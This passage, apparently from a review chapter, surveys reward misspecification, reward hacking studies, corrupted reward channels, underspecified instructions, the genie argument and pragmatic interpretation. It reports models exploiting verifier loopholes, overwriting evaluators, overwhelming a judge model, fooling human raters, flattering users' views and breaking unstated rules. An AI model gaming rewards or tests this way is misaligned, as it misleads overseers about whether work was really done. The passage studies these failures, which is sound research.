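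An error that the policy can trigger is much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi cite arithmetic experiments from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which one verifier also accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because using it gave too little advantage. How often the policy initially produces the trigger also matters, since training can only reinforce what the policy already does occasionally.

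*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) examines a more natural error in a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model explains why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing some of the request's ten features. The true reward is highest when the model cites only the features that determined the decision. One proxy reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing all ten always passed. In two training runs, the model came to cite 7.5 and 8.6 features on average. The proxy reward reached 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true reward raised it to 0.871, so the model could have learned the intended task. Training on the proxy did some harm in all ten repeat runs, although the amount varied.

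Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one set of mathematics problems, the correct answer appeared in the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number. For programming tasks, one verifier accepted any program that contained the word "else". To detect hacking, the researchers removed the loophole, either by replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one or by marking the response again with a correct verifier. They counted the response as hacking if it no longer succeeded.

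The models learned to use the loopholes. One calculated that some books could be arranged in 115,200 ways, then put a minus sign in front of the number. When the researchers hid the leaked answer behind up to three steps of calculation, the model took longer to exploit it but eventually earned nearly the full reward. Models also learned to exploit leaked answers when only about a quarter of the training problems contained one.

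The written reasoning often looked like an honest attempt, so Wang and colleagues tested for hacking by cutting the reasoning off at various points and making the model answer immediately. A model that relies on a loophole can often give the rewarded answer after very little reasoning. In one mathematics experiment, this method identified hacked responses with an F1 score near 1, while a much larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. The KL divergence grew in much the same way whether or not the model was hacking, so it did not help detect hacking.

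These planted loopholes are simpler than most real ones. Some tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, contain a loophole from the start because a guess can earn the reward. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy in training increasingly exceeds its accuracy on test questions as it learns to exploit both kinds of loophole.

A weak test suite does not always have such effects. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on the same tasks with either the original tests, which averaged about three per task, or a stricter set, which averaged about 105. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and about half of the wrongly rewarded programs in the main experiment had real bugs. Yet after 400 steps, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks, and the share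 of wrongly rewarded programs had not grown.

A likely reason is that the buggy programs differed from task to task, whereas adding a minus sign worked on every problem Wang and colleagues set. Training reinforces a trick much more strongly if it works on every task. For the coding assistant that repairs date functions, a few missing test dates may do little harm if each task has different gaps, but the assistant would benefit from learning a general way to recognise tested dates. Zhang used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and does not claim that the result holds for larger models or longer training.

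### When the reward signal itself is wrong

In the boat race, the program correctly computed a badly chosen score. A reward can also go wrong on its way to the agent, for example because a sensor breaks or the agent gains access to the program that scores it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, treat both cases in one framework. Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

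R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

The observed and true rewards may be equal in most states, but in the boat's lagoon the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. In another of the paper's examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading.

If rewards can be corrupted in any way, no agent can do well in every case. For every world with rewards between 0 and 1, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but corruption leaves the observed rewards the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

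The problem remains even if corruption is rare. Suppose a robot can stay in any of ten rooms, which show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and it knows that at most two readings are false. It settles in the room that shows 1. If that room is really worth 0.1 and the room that shows 0.1 is really worth 1, the robot loses 0.9 at every step. Everitt and colleagues proved that this can happen to an agent that maximises the observed reward. For almost all prior beliefs, it can also happen to an agent that treats the readings as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward.

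More optimisation doesn't help, because the robot learns about a room's reward only when it is in that room. If it returns, it gets the same false reading, and better planning only gets it there sooner. The robot needs to observe the room's reward from other rooms as well. If readings are false in at most two rooms, and the robot can observe each room's reward from at least five rooms, most of the readings for each room must be correct.

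Everitt and colleagues mention stories and occasional careful human evaluations as sources of such information. Language has an advantage over an ordinary reward here, since a person can tell the robot about the shower before it steps in. But language can be corrupted too, and Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. Another partial remedy is *quantilisation*, in which the agent picks at random among states with a high observed reward. If 100 rooms show high rewards and two of the readings are false, the agent picks a room with a false reading only 2% of the time.

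*Countdown-Code* (2026) tests for this problem. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target and write its solution in one file, but it can also edit the file that contains the test. If it makes the test pass with a wrong solution, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Gupta and Joshi report that hacking emerged in two of the eight cases that used reinforcement learning alone. In another study they cite, a small model that could overwrite its evaluator eventually did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the tasks.

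### Why designers still use rewards

Rewards that a program can check have produced some of the largest recent gains in what models can do, such as a rise in mathematics scores from 4.8% to 75.9%. Gupta and Joshi note that most open reasoning models now rely on these rewards.

A reward is also explicit, so designers can test it before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sample explanations of known quality and counted how often each verifier scored the worse of two higher. The verifier that rewarded citing everything did so 21% of the time, and one that checked only the final decision did no better than chance. Zhang collected 16 solutions to each task from the untrained model and looked for ones that passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation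 of 0.80.

Once designers find a flaw in a reward, they can often fix it. In the experiments behind *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, an agent learned to fill its messages with complicated code that overwhelmed the language model judging them. The developers added a check on style, and the hacking stopped. The developer with the date function can likewise add February 1900 and February 2100 to the tests, and the list of 24 memorised answers will no longer pass.

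Designers can update a learned reward model with fresh feedback. On Gao and colleagues' curve, covering a distance of 20 with one reward model brings an improvement of 5. Covering it in four stages of 5, each with a new reward model, would bring about 3 per stage, or 12 in total, if the constants stay the same and the distances add up. Each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each further update adds less than the last. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains. The content of the feedback matters too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a reward model trained only on an expert's scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of every update, while one that also learned from the expert's written comments was more robust.

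All these repairs depend on someone noticing the error, and a verifier that works well at first may become less reliable as the policy improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without a reference solution, caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Testing the verifier before training may therefore miss errors that the policy later learns to exploit, although researchers have yet to measure this directly during reinforcement learning.

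## How does an instruction lead an agent away from the intended goal?

An instruction can fail even if the agent does its best to follow it, because its wording may fit several behaviours when the developer wants only one. The table shows five ways this could happen with the coding assistant.

| Problem | Instruction | What the developer means | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous word or reference | "Sort the invoices by date." | By the date payment is due | Sort them by date of issue |
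| Unclear scope | "Never edit the tests." | Not during this repair | Leave an outdated test in place months later |
| Unstated default | "Free some space on the server." | Delete temporary files | Delete the only backup |
| Conflicting instructions | "Run every test" and "Finish by noon", when the tests take all day | Skip the slow tests | Miss the deadline |
| Vague standard | "Keep the function reasonably fast." | Under a second | Write one that takes ten seconds |

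A goal statement is *underspecified* when unintended behaviours also satisfy it. The conflicting pair of instructions has the opposite problem, since no behaviour satisfies both and the assistant has to drop one.

Whether the developer or the assistant made the error depends on what the assistant could have known. Almost any colleague would know not to delete the only backup, so an assistant that deletes it has misread the request. If the company has a private rule against touching a certain folder, the developer has to mention it, and leaving it out is an expression error.

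Vagueness can also be useful. The instruction "reasonably fast" allows a yearly report to take longer than a web page, whereas a developer using numbers would have to set a separate time limit for each.

### What people leave out

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, asked three junior researchers to use a *deep research agent*, a system that searches for sources and writes a long report with citations. Over two weeks, the researchers rewrote any question whose answer disappointed them. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question included information missing from the first. The first question lacked scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of those cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The sample is small, but the problem is probably common, because people who need to research a subject often don't yet know which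 terms and limits matter.

The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. Removing all of it lowered scores by 26% to 65%, judged by what the complete question had asked for. In the two agents whose citations the team checked, the share of citations that supported the text did not change significantly, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. One question concerned a drug that reduces bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, an agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs and airways, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

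Some missing details do no harm. When a question about treating zeolite with sodium hydroxide mentioned only "a mineral adsorbent" and "a base", the agent still discussed both substances and scored higher than before.

### When the missing part is a rule

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 practical jobs, such as setting directory permissions or writing a sales report. They wrote complete instructions for each job, and six further versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source is authoritative) or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. In a scheduling job, for example, the complete version prohibited access to certain material, the ambiguous one prohibited access only to what was clearly secret, and a third omitted the prohibition.

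The experiment tested five models (two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model's input and carry out its actions. Three attempts at each combination gave 20,160 runs. Automatic checks recorded whether the agent finished the job and whether it kept to the constraints in the complete version of the instruction, including any the agent had not been given.

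| Instructions | Finished the job | Kept to the constraints | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the instructions lacked a goal, the agents left most jobs unfinished, which a user would notice. Users would have no such warning of missing constraints, because the agents finished about as many jobs as they did with complete instructions, even though every finished job broke a rule.

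The 4.7% figure is probably not typical of ordinary work. Huang and colleagues deliberately supplied tools that led outside the constraints, and an agent can't reliably follow a rule it was never given. The result for ambiguous constraints is more worrying, because those agents were given some version of the rule and still violated its intended meaning in more than half of the runs.

The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with complete instructions but the lowest average success rates across the six incomplete versions.

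### Asking or guessing

An agent can often fill a gap in its instructions by asking. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%, so the program around a model can greatly affect how often it asks.

Huang and colleagues did not answer these questions, and a run that stopped to ask usually counted as unfinished. To estimate how much answers would have helped, they replaced the result of each run that asked with the same system's average result on the complete version of that job. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. An agent has an obvious reason to ask when it doesn't know what to produce, but it can carry on without noticing that a constraint is missing.

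The research agents also rarely asked for clarification. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark, and showed no awareness of a gap in the question in 55% to 74%. The other two agents asked in at most 2%. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and went ahead, but Wen and colleagues found that these answers usually lost more quality than answers from agents that noticed no gap, possibly because agents notice larger gaps more often.

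A model can identify a question as ambiguous when asked, yet still answer it without seeking clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer the questions, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Part of the apparent recognition was a bias, since many models also called clear questions ambiguous.

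Models were also better at spotting some kinds of ambiguity than others. People often attributed a question's ambiguity to its scope, such as whether "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" refers to a continent or a single battle. Models mentioned scope much less often than people did, and mentioned shared names more often.

Su and Cardie suggest that reward discourages models from showing doubt. If human raters prefer direct answers, training on their ratings will favour models that give them. The experiment did not test this explanation. If it is right, some misread instructions result partly from an earlier, badly chosen reward.

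People also often guess what an ambiguous instruction means. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines dialogues in which an architect tells someone else what to build, using phrases such as "that but on the other side". The human participants rarely asked what such phrases referred to. They acted on a guess, and some of the confusion surfaced later in the conversation. Language models sometimes asked immediately. Guessing is often better than asking when a mistake is easy to undo, such as a misplaced block, but not when the agent is about to delete a backup.

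An agent therefore has to learn when to ask as well as how. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting alone led models to ask about every query or to ask questions too vague to be useful. They trained a model with two rewards instead. One depends on whether the query was really ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other measures how much the user's reply helps, according to a separate model that stays fixed:

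gain = log p(correct answer, given the question and the reply) − log p(correct answer, given the question alone)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is ln 4, or about 1.4. A reply that leaves the probability unchanged gives a gain of zero.

Training can greatly improve how an agent asks for clarification. *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether to ask 84% of the time. In software tasks, the model in *Asking What Matters* (2026) performed as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. It favoured questions that were relevant to the task and answerable by a user. But a developer can only train an agent to ask about gaps that someone has thought to include in the training, so unstated rules are especially difficult.

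### Machines that take instructions literally

An older worry is that a machine will do exactly what people tell it to do. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automation with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* mentions the much older Greek myth of Tithonus, who gained immortality without lasting youth.

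Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory that runs for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. The danger came from the machine's speed as well as the wording of its instructions. If a machine acts too quickly for people to intervene, they have to be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) develops this theme into an argument about human values. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets the device to favour futures in which the mother is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck.

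The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different courses of events satisfy any short wish, including some that the person would hate.
2. The person judges them by many values, such as the mother's life, health and peace of mind, which don't reduce to one simple rule.
3. The person can't foresee every possibility, and so can't list all the exceptions in advance.
4. A powerful wish-granter can find far more possibilities than the person can, and chooses among them only by the wish as stated.
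5. Therefore, a wish is safe only if it includes all of the person's values or the wish-granter already shares them.

In Yudkowsky's words, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The Outcome Pump, however, takes as input a photograph that identifies the mother and a function of her distance from the building's centre. It doesn't understand English, and the user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" only for luck. The mother dies because that function is a badly chosen score, like the one in the boat race. The argument applies to a spoken request only if premise 4 is true of the listener, meaning that the listener considers only the literal words.

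### Do language models already know what people mean?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents don't have this problem. They use *language agent* to mean a language model together with files that record the agent's goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary language. They describe an experiment in which such agents lived in a simulated town. One agent had the goal of running in a local election and spent a day persuading the other residents to vote for it.

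When an agent's goal is a sentence, nobody has to write a reward function, and the model's common sense fills in what the sentence leaves out. An agent asked to put a red Lego block on a blue one won't flip the red block over instead, since models like GPT-4 can distinguish flipping a block from stacking it. If the agent is asked to win a boat race, it has no reason to circle in a lagoon to collect points.

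Language can also clarify goals that rewards leave ambiguous. In another cited experiment, researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it tended to choose the gem. The rewards were consistent with seeking either the colour or the shape. With a language agent, a person can say which one matters, even if the two have always appeared together.

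Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this makes a large difference to safety. They start from an estimated chance of about 10% that artificial general intelligence, once developed, causes an existential catastrophe because people lose control of it. Their illustrative calculations reduce this to between 0.05% and 1.9%. They assume these reductions, so the figures show how much the argument could matter if it is right but are not evidence for it.

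The experiments with vague requests support part of their case. An agent that writes about the wrong kind of bleeding has made a plausible guess, unlike a device that blows up a building to get someone out. Common sense can rule out absurd readings, but it can't supply facts that only the user knows, such as which folder is private. It may also become outdated. A commenter on the essay asked what would happen if the world changed and the model lacked a concept needed to understand the new situation.

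A further objection is that developers use reward to train the model that interprets the goal. In one case that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves describe, human judges rewarded an agent for appearing to grasp a ball, and it learned to hold its arm between the ball and the camera. Language models that learn from human approval likewise tend to vary their answers with the user's apparent views. Writing a goal in English doesn't remove such habits. The user no longer has to design a reward for each task, but still depends on the rewards that the model's developers chose.

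A model may also understand a goal without being motivated by it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that a future model could plan a Valentine's Day party in a way that secretly serves its own goals. They reply that the model wouldn't know its outputs were controlling an agent, and that its weights wouldn't change as it worked, so any long-term plan would have to be stored in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

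We can no longer assume that a model doesn't know it is controlling an agent, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models specifically for deep research, and a harness gives the model a list of the tools it can use. The readable memory is still an advantage, but it helps only if what the agent writes reflects what it will do. Højmark and colleagues' caution about written reasoning also applies to this memory.

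### Does this weaken the genie argument?

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 should make people more optimistic, including Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The essay distinguishes three things a system might do:

- understand human values;
- say openly which outcomes are good, so that people can use its judgements;
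- care about human values, so that they guide its own actions.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about them. But MIRI's researchers had also said it was difficult to specify a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett disagreed, arguing that GPT-4 could already tell them apart nearly as well as an average person, and that it generally did what users meant instead of what they literally said.

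Barnett cited a 2017 talk by Nate Soares as evidence that MIRI had expected more trouble. In the talk, Soares called the enchanted broom in the film *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the original essay objecting to people who cited it as proof that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values. He wrote that the complexity of those values matters because people would have to get a superintelligence to want what humans value. Barnett quotes Soares saying something similar, that the hard part is making the AI care. On this view, a system could know exactly what its user meant and still pursue something else.

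Much of the exchange was about what MIRI had said, but a year later Barnett restated the main point without relying on that history. Around 2015, many writers on AI safety imagined a system that would rigidly follow a flawed goal to an extreme conclusion. Current language models, however, usually carry out instructions as their users intend.

This is good evidence that premise 4 does not describe how today's models handle ordinary requests. It is weaker evidence about a much more capable system, which could find possibilities that no user or trainer had considered. If developers used a model's moral judgements as a score for another agent to maximise, they would also face the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

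### Whose instructions count?

An agent that follows instructions in language also has to decide whose instructions to follow. Web pages, emails and files reach a language model as text, just as the user's request does, and any of them may contain a sentence that looks like an instruction. Huang and colleagues list several benchmarks that test how agents handle instructions from such sources. A score from an automatic test usually reaches the training process separately, so a web page can't change it just by containing a number. But if a language model assigns the score after reading the page, instructions on the page could influence the score.

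Developers set rules about which sources of instructions take priority. A common order puts the company that trained the model first, then the business that provides the product, and then the user. Text that the agent finds while working counts as information and has no authority of its own.

An order of priority can resolve some conflicts between instructions. If the business forbids all edits to its tests and a user asks for one, the assistant should refuse because the business ranks above the user. The order doesn't help when both instructions come from the same person, such as a developer who wants every test run and the work finished by noon when there isn't time for both. The assistant also has to interpret the priority rules. When a user says "follow the setup steps in this file", the steps gain the user's authority. If the file also says to delete old invoices, the assistant has to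 judge whether that is part of the setup.

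## How can a listener work out what the speaker meant?

The sentence "some of the tests are out of date" is literally true even if all of them are. But if a developer said it to the coding assistant, most people would understand that some of the tests are fine, and the developer would be annoyed if the assistant replaced them all. A *literal listener* uses only the conventional meaning of a message. A *pragmatic listener* also considers why the speaker chose that message over others.

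### Grice's account of conversation

The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that people treat conversation as a cooperative activity. Listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, to have evidence for it, to be relevant and to be clear. Grice compared this with practical help, where someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

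In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the remark would be irrelevant if the garage were shut. The driver has no reason to doubt that the passer-by wants to help, and the passer-by knows the driver can follow this reasoning. So the driver can infer that the garage is probably open. Grice called such an unstated message an *implicature*. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, for example by adding "but it may be shut today".

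The same words can have different implicatures in different contexts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example "Some athletes smoke", which usually implies that not all of them do. In reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?", it implies that the speaker doesn't know. Similarly, if the developer has looked at only three tests, "some are out of date" doesn't imply that the others are fine. The assistant needs to know what the developer has seen to work out what "some" implies.

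### The Rational Speech Acts model

Grice described this reasoning in words, and the *Rational Speech Acts* model turns it into a three-step calculation. *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023) explains the steps using the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies".

A literal listener rules out every state of the world w in which the utterance u is false, and otherwise keeps its prior beliefs P(w):

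L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A speaker who knows the true state then prefers utterances that would lead this literal listener to it:

S₁(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^α

The number α, the *inverse temperature*, sets how strongly the speaker prefers the most informative utterance. At 0 the speaker picks at random, and at very high values the speaker always picks the best. The full model also subtracts a cost for utterances that are long or hard to produce, which this example ignores. Finally, a pragmatic listener hears the utterance and reasons backwards to the state that probably led the speaker to choose it:

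L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) × P(w)

Suppose Alex ate either some but not all of the cookies or all of them, and the two states are equally likely beforehand. The speaker can say either "some" or "all", and α is 1.

| | Not all | All |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief after "some" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's belief after "all" | 0 | 1 |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief after "some" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

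If Alex left some cookies, the speaker has to say "some", because "all" would be false. If Alex ate them all, the literal listener would assign the truth a probability of 1/2 after hearing "some" and 1 after hearing "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1), or 1/3. The pragmatic listener compares 1 with 1/3 and gives "not all" a probability of 3/4. With an α of 2, this rises to 5/6, since a more careful speaker would be less likely to say "some" when "all" was true.

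In the model, the listener's prior beliefs also matter. If Alex finishes the cookies nine times out of ten, hearing "some" raises the probability of "not all" from 10% to only 19%. But Degen notes that early evidence suggests people's prior beliefs affect their reading of "some" less than the model predicts.

The inference also depends on what else the speaker could have said. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) describes a game with three faces, one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses and one with neither. The speaker can say either "my friend has glasses" or "my friend has a hat", and says the first. People tend to choose the face with only glasses, because a speaker who meant the face with both would probably have mentioned the hat. The arithmetic is the same as for the cookies, and again gives this choice a probability of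 3/4. If the speaker had no way to mention hats, the two faces with glasses would remain equally likely.

In a similar game with geometric shapes, participants divided $100 in bets among the possible meanings. Once the researchers had measured participants' prior expectations, the model's predictions closely matched the average bets. This supports the model as an account of what listeners assume about speakers. But Goodman and Frank note that real speakers often say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat", and have to choose their words under time pressure.

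### Reading a reward as evidence

The same reasoning applies when the message is a numerical reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. They compared the designer to the speaker in models of pragmatic language.

Their example is an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward with those in mind. After she deploys the robot, it comes across lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through it.

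*Inverse reward design* starts from an assumption about how designers work. They tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true reward a robot would be expected to earn in those situations by following the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. As in the cookie example, the robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to the true rewards that are plausible.

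Suppose Alice's true reward for crossing a square of lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. She wrote the robot's reward with lava-free places in mind, where all three values lead to the same behaviour, so what she wrote gives no evidence about which value is right. The robot learns that Alice prefers dirt to grass, but it still assigns equal probability to the three values for lava.

A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it if it maximises the average reward. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves 3 points' worth of time. Its average value over the three possibilities is still 3, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. The shortcut is then worth −7, so the robot goes round.

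"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in simulated grid worlds. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and the target, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava far less often than robots that maximised the written reward. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. All the robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The robots that maximised the written reward did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target. The robots that used inverse reward design did worse because they had to infer the plausible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which is harder than inferring them from the raw measurements.

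A further experiment imitated the boat race, where scoring points usually, but not always, goes with winning. The robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. In the test, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as a target. A robot that took the written reward literally might head for the lava, depending on which sensor the reward used. The robot with inverse reward design took into account that Alice could equally well have written her reward for either sensor, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

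One drawback of the method is that a robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The method also requires information about which situations the designer had in mind, and the true reward has to be close to one that the model treats as possible. The model assumes that designers' mistakes are independent of one another, but people may repeat the same kind of mistake. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show how well the assumption about designers fits real people.

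Whether a message is taken literally depends on the reader, not the channel. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump would be just as dangerous if it read English literally, and a robot can interpret a reward pragmatically. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights takes every score at face value. When the coding assistant earns full marks for a list of 24 memorised dates, the algorithm reinforces that answer, even though the developer had only 2023 and 2024 in mind. Comparing a language model that reads a request with a policy trained on a score therefore partly compares two kinds of reader.

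### Advice for mushroom foragers

Sumers and colleagues applied this approach to their mushroom forager. The nine kinds of mushroom combine three colours with three textures, and each patch contains three different kinds, which gives the 84 possible patches. Each colour and texture is worth a whole number from −2 to 2. The guide knows these values but can see only the first patch.

The number of patches that the forager will visit on the strength of one piece of advice is the *horizon*, H. It measures the forager's autonomy. With an H of 1, the guide supervises its only choice, and with a large H it acts mostly alone. A helpful guide chooses the advice u with the highest

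U(u) = (1/H) × reward in the first patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward over all possible patches

If the horizon H is 4, the first patch gets a quarter of the weight. In one simulation, a guide with a short horizon recommended the spotted red mushroom, the best one in view. With a longer horizon, it warned that blue was bad. With a still longer one, it described the value of green, which made no difference in the first patch but mattered most later. Instructions therefore work better for a single supervised choice, and descriptions work better when the listener will act alone for a long period. Larger patches also favor instructions, because one feature may no longer be enough to single out the best mushroom.

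A literal forager that hears "pick the spotted red one" learns nothing it can use in a patch without spotted red mushrooms. If the first patch also had a spotted blue mushroom, a pragmatic forager can infer that red is probably worth more than blue. How far to trust such inferences depends on the guide's horizon, meaning how many patches the guide had in mind. A guide thinking only about the first patch may have named the best of several bad mushrooms, whereas one thinking about many patches probably chose advice that applies widely.

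The forager usually doesn't know which kind of guide it has. One solution is to consider every combination of horizon and feature values, work out how likely each would make the guide's words, and then add up the results over the horizons:

L₁(values | advice, patch) ∝ sum over H of S₁(advice | values, patch, H) × P(H) × P(values)

The form of the advice is a clue to the speaker's horizon, because speakers tend to give instructions when their horizon is short and descriptions when it is long.

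To see whether people behave like the model's guide, Sumers and colleagues asked 119 people online to advise tourists picking mushrooms, and kept the data from the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each advised 28 tourists, giving 2,772 pieces of advice. A tourist visited one, two or four patches, and the participant saw only the first. Participants chose an instruction or a description from menus and never learned how the tourist had done. They favoured instructions for tourists who visited one patch and descriptions for those who visited two or four.

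The researchers then gave this advice to simulated foragers. The table shows the average reward each would earn per mushroom across all 84 patches. It also shows the regret, or missed reward, for foragers that started from the advice and then learned from their own experience over 25 choices.

| Forager | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, always assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
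| Pragmatic, always assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Even literal advice reduced regret by about 16%, and the best pragmatic forager reduced it by 22%. A literal forager told to pick one kind of mushroom has to keep picking it wherever it grows, even after learning that another kind is worth more. This happened often, because 57% of the instructions named a kind that was not the best overall.

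The forager that inferred the horizon earned slightly more future reward than the one that knew it. Participants didn't always adapt their advice to the number of patches as the theory predicts, so the true number was an imperfect guide to what they meant. But the forager that knew the horizon had lower regret, probably because the other forager remained less certain.

The overall averages obscure a large difference between instructions and descriptions. Compared with a literal reading, inferring the horizon raised the future reward from instructions by 0.42 but lowered it from descriptions by 0.07. The model assumes that the guide cares only about the forager's reward and may exaggerate, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. The pragmatic forager therefore doubted the exact values it heard. But participants nearly always told the truth, so the forager would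 have done better to interpret descriptions literally.

### When the listener is wrong about the speaker

The loss on descriptions is a mild case of a general problem. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied robots that learn a goal by watching a person act. In their terms, a *literal* person simply does the task, while a *pedagogic* person chooses actions that will teach the robot what they want. A robot is literal or pedagogic depending on which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

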